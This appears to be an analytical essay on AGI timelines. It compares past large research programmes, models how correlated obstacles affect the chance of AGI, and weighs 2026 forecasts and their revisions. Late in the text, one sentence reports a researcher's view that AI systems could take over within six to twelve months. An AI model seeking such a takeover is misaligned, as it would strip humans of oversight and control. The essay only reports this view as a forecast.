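Together the two pauses lasted less than four weeks. At the recent pace of progress, METR's time horizon takes about 16 weeks to double, so the pauses can't have set OpenAI back by more than a quarter of a doubling. They show that a leading company will stop its most important work when something goes wrong, and a more serious accident could lead to a longer pause. But a company that stopped alone for a year would lose customers and researchers to its rivals.

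The effect of a longer pause would also depend on whether companies stopped only large training runs or chip purchases as well. If every company suspended large training runs for a year but kept buying chips at the current pace, installed compute would grow 2.6-fold. The first runs after the pause could then be 2.6 times as large, which would make up part of the lost time. If companies also stopped buying chips, they would have no extra chips to use after the pause, and factories that had lost a year of orders might take more than a year to return to their earlier growth.

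## Earlier large research programmes that succeeded or failed

A research programme can keep its funding for a decade and still miss its goal. Forecasters often estimate this risk from a reference class, which is a group of similar past cases. The nine programmes below all had an ambitious technical goal and a lot of money.

| Programme | Goal | Money | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Build an atomic bomb | $2.2 billion | 1944 in the original estimate | First test in July 1945 |
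| Apollo, 1960–73 | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | $19.4 billion | End of 1969 | Landing in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | Read the full sequence of human DNA | About $3 billion | 2005 | Essentially complete in 2003 |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Build computers that reason | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | 1992 | Missed many of its goals |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence | $1 billion | About ten years | Some useful parts, no machine intelligence |
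| War on cancer, US, from 1971 | Cure cancer | More than $100 billion | None in law, though campaigners hoped for 1976 | No general cure, but a death rate about a third below its 1991 peak |
| Controlled fusion, from the 1950s | Generate electricity from nuclear fusion | Tens of billions of dollars | Repeatedly postponed | No commercial power station |
| Human Brain Project, EU, 2013–23 | Simulate a whole human brain | €607 million | 2023 | Brain maps and software, no whole-brain simulation |
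| Driverless cars, from 2009 | Replace the driver | Roughly $100 billion by 2022 | Many promises for 2017 to 2021 | A taxi service in some American cities |

Three of the nine programmes reached their goal on time or less than a year late. Driverless cars reached theirs years late, and only in some places. The other five have not reached their original goal.

The amount of money spent does little to explain why some programmes succeeded and others failed. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares the first two programmes with American energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. In 2008 dollars, the energy research cost $118 billion over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion or the Manhattan Project's $22 billion, yet most people consider it less successful. Apollo had a single goal, and the government was its only customer.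 Energy research had to find varied sources of energy, protect the environment and produce something private companies would buy, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

Fusion is also weaker evidence that heavily funded research can fail than its reputation suggests. A 1980 American law called for a demonstration plant by about 2000, at an expected cost of around $20 billion over 20 years, but Congress never provided money on that scale.

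### The Manhattan Project's parallel methods

An atomic bomb needs kilograms of either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium hardly exists in nature and has to be made in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which material could be produced in time, so the Manhattan Project built factories for both, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington.

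Oak Ridge used three methods to enrich uranium. One used giant magnets, another forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and the third relied on a difference in temperature. All three had serious problems. In the end, engineers ran them partly in sequence, feeding uranium enriched at one plant into another for further enrichment.

The plutonium work nearly failed for a different reason. Scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons, so a gun-type bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. They switched to squeezing a ball of plutonium with explosives, which a small group had been studying since 1943, and tested that design in July 1945.

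If the project had relied on plutonium and the gun design alone, it would have had no bomb that summer, and with uranium alone it would have had enough material for one. Pursuing several approaches at once was expensive. Stine puts the final cost at $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of about $148 million. More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and only about 4% to Los Alamos.

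Apollo was an engineering project based on well-developed science. Fabius Maximus' *Could a new “Manhattan Project” produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) argues that the Manhattan Project was too, and some people think we can learn little from either about research with an uncertain outcome. But the science behind the bomb was less developed. In the summer of 1942 chemists had made only specks of plutonium, and the first controlled chain reaction took place that December, the same month that President Roosevelt gave final approval. Still, scientists knew enough physics to estimate roughly how much material they would need. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate how much compute AGI needs.

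### Three questions about each programme

Three features might help explain the outcomes: whether the core method had worked at small scale before the programme expanded, whether people could measure progress along the way, and whether they tried real alternatives at the same time.

| Programme | Core method worked at small scale? | Clear measure of progress? | Alternatives tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
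| Manhattan Project | Partly | Yes, the amount of bomb material | Yes |
| Apollo | Mostly, since rockets had carried people into space | Yes, a series of test flights | Engineers compared several plans and chose one |
| Human Genome Project | Yes, on short stretches of DNA | Yes, the amount of DNA read and the cost | Yes, a private rival used another method |
| Fifth Generation | Yes, in small programs | Speed, but not usefulness | Few |
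| Strategic Computing | Yes, for some separate parts | For the parts more than the whole | Few for any one part |
| War on cancer | For a few cancers | Yes, but death rates change slowly | Yes |
| Controlled fusion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human Brain Project | Only for a tiny piece of rat brain | None that everyone accepted | Many projects with few links between them |
| Driverless cars | Yes, on test courses | Yes, miles and crashes | Yes |

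The four programmes that reached their goals, counting driverless cars, all had a clear measure of progress and a core method that at least partly worked. But fusion and cancer research also had clear measures, along with many competing methods. Fusion researchers took about 70 years to get more energy out of their fuel than they put in. An American laboratory first did this in December 2022, but its lasers drew roughly a hundred times more energy from the grid than the fuel released.

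These answers are judgements made with hindsight. Anyone who knows that Strategic Computing failed can easily see that its measures of progress were poor.

#### Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing is the closest precedent for today's work on AGI. Through this programme, DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together. It planned to demonstrate the results in an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* explains that people often judged the whole programme by these three projects.

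*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) finds that the programme's speech recognition work met or exceeded its targets and that the navy got two useful planning systems. But computer vision could not reliably turn camera data into a coherent picture, so the vehicle never did what DARPA had promised. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, also fell short. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected into a working whole. They suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's projects fail, because the agency deliberately takes big risks.

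#### The Fifth Generation and the Human Brain Project

Japan's Fifth Generation project relied on a single approach, building computers that could run many steps of formal logic at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the number of engineers at around 100. They built working machines, but the market had changed. A 1992 New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, explains that the approach looked sensible in 1982 but was at odds with the industry's direction ten years later.

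Supporters judge the project more kindly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praises its gains from running calculations in parallel. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was basic research and never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive. Yet it failed by the standard of its original goals, which, as Shapiro (1992) quotes them, included systems suitable for "the major computer applications of the next decade".

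The Human Brain Project had a target but no agreed way to reach it. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts how its founder promised to simulate the brain down to its cells within ten years. In 2014 the leadership cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter. One critic complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) is much more positive and highlights the project's brain atlases and brain-inspired computing. Both views can be right, because a programme can produce good science and still miss its goal.

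### When funding for AI collapsed

AI research has been through several periods of disappointment and falling budgets, known as AI winters. In 1966 a critical report led the American government to cut its spending on machine translation. In Britain, a 1973 report led to similar cuts in AI research, and DARPA also reduced its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Another winter began in the late 1980s, when expert systems proved expensive to maintain and ordinary computers replaced the specialised machines that ran them.

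In each period, programs that worked on small, tidy problems had failed on larger ones. By contrast, today's models have so far improved as companies made them larger, and they have far more users. But a winter can come even when a technology has customers. The computer maker Digital Equipment saved millions of dollars a year with an expert system that checked orders, and the expert-system industry still collapsed.

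The AI winters did not stop progress permanently. A few researchers kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, while computers became cheaper. Use of neural networks grew rapidly from 2012, once there was enough compute and data to train large ones.

### Driverless cars

DARPA returned to autonomous vehicles in 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about seven of the 142 miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.

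Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. This took eight years in one suburban area and nearly twelve in a large, busy city, rather than the promised five. Several competitors gave up. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

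The early demonstrations were misleading because serious mistakes are rare even for bad drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives a rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers, or one every 246,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a two-in-three chance of completing a 10,000-mile test without a crash. Developers needed millions of miles to find the unusual situations their cars couldn't handle.

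Waymo's cars now have a good safety record. TechSpot's figures come from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent, insurer-funded research group. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, over which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles. But Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that researchers have to adjust the data considerably, since companies must report crashes that human drivers would not. In its own analysis of 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

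The IIHS data end before November 2025, when Waymo began offering the public driverless rides on freeways. Those rides have gone much less well, and seventeen years after Google started, the system can still fail when traffic cones are arranged in an unusual way. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides to update its software. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted the service on 11 November because similar incidents had continued. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

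Growth in Waymo's ridership has also slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, about fivefold a year, and projected a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. The Miami Herald reported 500,000 in May 2026, so growth had fallen to about twofold a year. Demand in California reached a record in September, but *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

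Driverless cars give both optimists and sceptics about AGI reason for caution. Brin's date was far too early, but a sceptic who decided in 2019 that the technology would never work was also wrong. If AGI overran Hassabis's forecast by the same proportion as driverless cars overran Brin's, it would arrive between 2032 and 2036 instead of about 2030. One case can't establish how much to adjust AGI forecasts, but it shows that a prediction about a technology can be right even when its date is wrong.

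### How much can nine cases prove?

Three of the nine programmes succeeded on time or nearly so, a rate of 33%. Even if the nine were a random sample from a large number of similar programmes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 70%. They are not a random sample, because people remember programmes that succeeded or failed spectacularly and forget the ones that produced modest results and closed.

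Samples of less famous programmes have problems too. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reviews a set of American nuclear energy programmes and finds that two projects at least partly succeeded. AIP's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994) draws on a review of 30 large projects, including a particle accelerator that was still on its original budget of $293 million. But building another accelerator is much less uncertain than inventing AGI, so a high success rate for such projects would overstate AGI's chances.

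An optimist and a sceptic can also reach opposite forecasts by choosing different reference classes, each of which seems reasonable. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project all succeeded. The three programmes that tried to build some form of machine intelligence (the Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing and driverless cars) all missed their deadlines.

Judging programmes by their stated goals can make them look worse than they were. Scientific American quotes a neuroscientist who doubts that the Human Brain Project would have got its money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal", and Roland and Shiman make a similar point about Strategic Computing. When funding depends on bold promises, many useful programmes will miss their targets. AI company leaders also have to raise money, so the dates they predict for AGI may be too early for the same reason.

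Unlike most of these programmes, AI companies sell products along the way, and this difference matters more than the size of the sample. Stine notes that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose quickly and then fell quickly as political priorities changed. AI companies can partly pay for the next model with sales of the last one, and they learn from customers where their models fail. But they also have to keep satisfying those customers and their investors, which the Manhattan Project never had to do.

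There is also no agreement on what would count as achieving AGI. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon, but a company could announce AGI under a loose definition while its critics applied a stricter one. A similar argument arose over whether the Fifth Generation project had met its goals, even though those goals were less vague.

### Which programmes does present AI resemble?

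The case for optimism is that AI was already improving with scale before the largest investments began. That makes AI more like the Human Genome Project, which expanded a method that already worked, than like fusion. Benchmarks and time horizons also give quick feedback on progress in programming and mathematics. Several rich companies are competing, so one company's bad decision need not hold back the field.

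Strategic Computing is the better comparison for open-ended work. AI can write software, prove theorems and answer customers' questions, but Andon Labs' agents still could not combine such skills well enough to run a shop profitably. Open-ended work also has much poorer measures of progress. Experience with driverless cars suggests that the last stage, handling rare problems without help, can take longer than everything before it.

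Current AI research differs most from the Manhattan Project in that its approaches are less independent. Uranium and plutonium were separate ways to get a bomb, so either could fail without stopping the other. Three of the four routes to better AI depend on pretraining, and the leading companies use broadly similar neural networks. If that kind of network could not learn on the job or judge open-ended work, most of the industry would face the same problem at once.

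## From separate routes to a probability and a date

Having several routes to AGI raises the chance of reaching it only if the routes can fail separately. Suppose three routes could each reach AGI without the others, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, so the chance that at least one reaches AGI is 87.5%.

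Now suppose one obstacle stops all three routes 40% of the time, and otherwise each independently has a one-in-six chance of failing. Each route still fails half the time, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. But all three fail together about 40% of the time, so the chance of AGI drops to about 60%.

| Chance of an obstacle that stops every route | All three routes fail | All four fail, if researchers add a route with the same odds |
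|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 24% | 22% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |

Someone who studied each route separately would find a 50% failure rate in every row. Adding a route halves the risk that all of them fail if their failures are independent, but barely reduces it if the main danger is something that would make them all fail together.

Even this example flatters AI's position, because the other routes all depend on pretraining and so are not complete alternatives to it.

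### Which obstacles are shared?

A shortage of good text mainly affects pretraining, and high running costs mainly affect longer thinking and agents. Companies can work around these problems by shifting money to another route. They can't do that if chip production slows, war cuts off Taiwan's chip supply or governments impose a pause, because every route needs compute. These shared obstacles would probably delay AGI by years, so they matter much more for a forecast of AGI by 2030 than for one of AGI by 2060.

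Poor feedback on open-ended work could be a longer-lasting obstacle. It limits reinforcement learning directly, and agents and longer thinking can't easily make up for judgement that the model never learned. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that faster AI research might not remove this obstacle either, because an AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely.

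### Ten steps multiplied together

Sceptics can get a very low probability by treating AGI as a series of conditions that must all be met instead of a choice of routes. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists ten such conditions, estimates the chance of meeting each by 2043 assuming the earlier ones are met, and multiplies the estimates.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
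|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
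| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Any long chain of this kind tends to give a low probability. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and even ten at 90% give only 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and discuss two errors that would make their result unfair.

One mistake is to overlook alternative ways of reaching the goal. They reply that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. The other mistake is to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had not happened. For example, a world that has already invented AGI would have much stronger reasons to build chip factories. They reply that they allowed for this by assuming faster factory building than they would otherwise expect, but also higher risks of war and regulation, because AGI would frighten governments.

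This defence is sound in principle, since multiplying conditional probabilities gives the chance that all ten steps succeed. But people find it hard to imagine nine successes before estimating the tenth. If the ten figures had been unconditional estimates, that chance could have been anything up to 16%, the lowest figure in the list.

Much of the pessimism also comes from the definition of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest about AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost, which they took to include physical work and large-scale deployment. Todd's definition doesn't require robots, a limit on cost or mass production. Removing the steps for those three requirements and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the probability from 0.4% to 9%.

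Their lowest probability, for the step on running costs, looks too low in hindsight. They based it on the human brain, which they thought performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and they expected chips to remain far too expensive to match it. But AI agents already complete many of METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a human would cost. This suggests that an AI can do valuable mental work without performing as many calculations as the brain, though it doesn't establish what AGI would cost. Raising the probability of this step to 80% would still bring the overall probability to only 2%.

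The forecast of AGI within a few years requires all five claims behind it to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 59%. At 80% each it is 33%, and at 70% it is 17%. Two people who differ by only ten percentage points on each claim will therefore disagree sharply about the forecast.

### Do new routes keep appearing?

In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd argues that if one route fails, researchers will find another as long as compute and research talent keep growing. He says they have found a new one every year or two and made a more fundamental advance about every ten years.

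A longer record is less regular. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026 by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the landmarks that led to today's models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning, which trains much larger networks, in 2010
- the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017
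- chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022
- models that reason before they answer in 2024

Since 1967, the gaps between landmarks have been 43, seven, five and two years. Some of that acceleration is probably real, because far more people now work on AI. But recent history also looks busier because people remember small advances from 2022 better than those from 1975. The last two landmarks also improved the language models of 2017, so they could not have replaced pretraining if it had failed.

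Alexander estimates how long a larger advance might take with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which assumes that a wait is likely to last about as long again as it already has. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

chance = t / (a + t)

Language models were nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The chance of one by the end of 2030 is about one in three, and the chance of an advance as large as deep learning by then is about one in five.

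The rule is crude. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, it would have predicted the next one for 1985, with a 21% chance of a wait as long as the actual one, which lasted until 2010. Alexander expects the next advance sooner than the rule suggests because there are now many more researchers.

He also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while the old one still works. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying ideas that already exist, then use their enormous stock of chips on whichever worked. Reasoning models fit this account, since they took off in 2024 just as people began to worry about pretraining. But companies already have strong commercial reasons to want AI that learns on the job, and Wiblin found no progress on it in late 2025, so if an existing idea would solve the problem, nobody has recognised it.

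Yarrow Bouchard, the sceptic who stressed how slowly AI learns, thinks a new approach is extremely unlikely to get from first idea to AGI within seven years. The obvious objection is that language models made huge progress in that time. OpenAI described the first GPT in 2018, and by 2025 language models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Bouchard replies that they still had not reached AGI.

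Researchers will probably find more modest improvements by 2030, but it is much less certain that they will find one that fixes AI's weakness at open-ended work. Todd's condition may also fail when a new route is needed, because growth in compute will probably slow at about that time.

### Why so much of the probability comes before the early 2030s

The expected slowdown also affects when AGI is most likely to arrive. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so suppose that each tenfold increase has a 15% chance of producing it if the earlier ones did not. The faster effective compute grows, the more likely AGI is to arrive in a given year if it has not already.

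| Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Chance of AGI each year |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year, Todd's estimate of the recent pace | 11 months | 16% |
| 4.7-fold a year, if chip supply slows but algorithms keep improving | 18 months | 10% |
| One-third of the recent pace, if both slow | 33 months | 6% |

A reader commenting on Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* makes the same argument in words. The reader expects scaling to slow between about 2028 and 2034, even if AI sells well, because each further step costs exponentially more. To the extent that AGI depends on scaling, it is therefore more likely to arrive in a given year before 2030 than in a given year after.

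Todd gives a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30% to a medium one, in which those effects arrive before 2036. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including decades of excellent tools that never become AGI. He assumes no major pause and warns that his figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

If the fast scenario ends in 2029, these figures imply that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has about a 15% chance of arriving each year until then and an 11% chance each year from 2030 to 2035. The yearly chance falls by only about a quarter. Probability is concentrated in the near term mostly because AGI has already arrived by 2030 in 40% of cases, which leaves fewer cases in which it could arrive later.

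### How the forecasts compare

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median had moved to November 2027. That is six months earlier than the date his simple uplift formula gives, because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own development.

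His two co-forecasters used the same model but chose some different inputs and adjusted its results differently. The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland moved his dates later to allow for data shortages and mistakes in the model. Halstead found the model overconfident and cut its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

Other forecasters consider broader abilities. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Bouchard defines it as AI that matches people's reliability, originality and ability to learn from very few examples, and in October 2025 put the chance of reaching it within seven years at well below 0.1%.

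| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | Same | 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 90% by January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated coder | Same | 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030, 90% by October 2070 |
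| Todd, October 2026 | AI with transformative effects | No major pause | 40% within a few years, 70% before 2036 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
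| Bouchard, October 2025 | AI that matches people in learning, reliability and originality | None stated | Less than 0.1% by October 2032 |

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its date. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. If there were a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent one by then, the overall chance would fall to 48%, and the median date would move past January 2030.

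Bouchard's figure is hard to defend, even for someone who accepts most of the argument for it. Bouchard claims to be more than 95% confident in it, which leaves up to a 5% chance that it is wrong. If that chance is the full 5%, and Todd's 40% is right in those cases, the overall chance is 2%, at least twenty times Bouchard's limit.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

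They calculate from METR's report that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

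When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed but reached no firm conclusion, and they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. METR's estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is also tentative. Tadepalli objects that the METR report concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks progress will stall between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats experts at everything has no reason to change their mind because of the report.

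Others have made similar revisions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who popularised the objection that AI can't learn on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. In the general press, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

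These revisions shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence. Much of the change is a response to the same METR report, so if METR overestimated AI's contribution, many of the new forecasts are too early.

### Definitions or disagreement?

Forecast dates differ partly because forecasters use different definitions. According to Todd's summary, the AI Futures Project has expected AI that beats experts at almost everything to arrive one to three years after an automated coder. A forecast of an automated coder in 2028 could therefore agree with a forecast of expert-beating AI in 2030.

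But people also disagree when they use the same definition. In August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder were 26 months apart, and their 90% dates were 40 years apart, even though they work together, share their evidence and use the same model. A reader of Lifland and colleagues' August post pointed out that the two men's forecasts had not converged as the predicted dates approached.

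The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. At the recent pace, the three-hour time horizon of September 2026 would reach eight hours by about February 2027. The median expert's date for this narrow, clearly defined milestone was therefore about three years later than the trend's.

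So most of the gap between Todd's implied median of about 2031 and the panel's 2050 is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The panel's stricter definition must account for some of it, but exactly how much is unknown because no survey has asked the same people for dates under both definitions.

### What is wrong with the survey questions?

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

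The question is also about when experts will agree that a system meets the definition, which could happen years after the first system does. And the panel answered before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and before METR's report on Anthropic.

The panel's median answers don't fit together well either. Experts expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching eight hours by 2030 would then require about the same proportional increase, but over three years instead of eight months. Perhaps they expected a sharp slowdown, or few of them compared their two answers.

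In an earlier survey, the institute asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a description gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure of it. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

Small changes in a question's wording can move forecast dates by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079. These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations consist of tasks, although some respondents may have thought people would keep certain jobs even if AI could do them.

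Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that 76% of its 475 respondents in March 2025 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The question didn't cover timing, so Hassabis, who suspects that one or two ingredients are missing, could agree with the majority and still expect AGI in 2030. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning, which was then only starting to grow.

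Voss's headline refers to a forecast Kokotajlo made in January 2026, but he had replaced it with earlier dates by the time the article appeared in October.

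## Telling evidence from hype

Hype is more confidence than the evidence supports. If the evidence justified a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, calling it certain would be hype, and calling it impossible would be the same mistake in the other direction. A prediction can be hype even if it comes true, just as someone who is sure that a coin will land heads is overconfident even if it does.

A claim can also serve the speaker without being hype. If Nvidia's chief executive tells investors that demand for AI chips is strong, that helps the share price, but the company's accounts also show that quarterly revenue has doubled in a year. A speaker's interests are a good reason to look for evidence like this, but not to ignore it.

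### Who gains from which forecast

Company leaders who expect AGI within a few years find it easier to raise money, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking investors for tens of billions of dollars. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls such forecasts marketing. Voss quotes him as saying that some people making them are "deliberately lowering the bar" for AGI.

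The leaders' own staff seem to believe the forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults and found that 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

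These answers count against the idea that leaders are selling a story they know to be false. They are weaker evidence that the story is true, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees benefit if the company grows. But employees also know the technology well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time a suitable task takes by at least three quarters.

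Safety advocates also have an incentive to predict early dates, because a danger two years away attracts more attention and donations than one 30 years away. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs for their model that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. But advocates lose credibility if they raise a false alarm, especially if their best-known work has a year in its title, as AI 2027 does.

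Sceptics have reputations to protect. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, so he would be badly wrong if larger language models reached AGI without it. Commercial interests can also favour scepticism. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, competes with AI forecasting systems. It complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a blog summary of a survey about such systems lost the nuance of the full report. The complaint suits Good Judgment, but anyone can check it by comparing the summary with the report.

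News outlets benefit from surprise, so an expert who changes a forecast by several years in either direction makes a much better headline than Hassabis, who has been saying "about 2030" for almost two years.

### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most were too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were usually the only group that expected too much, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

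The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI's models solved one in September 2026. A different group of experts was less pessimistic in 2025. The median panellist in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

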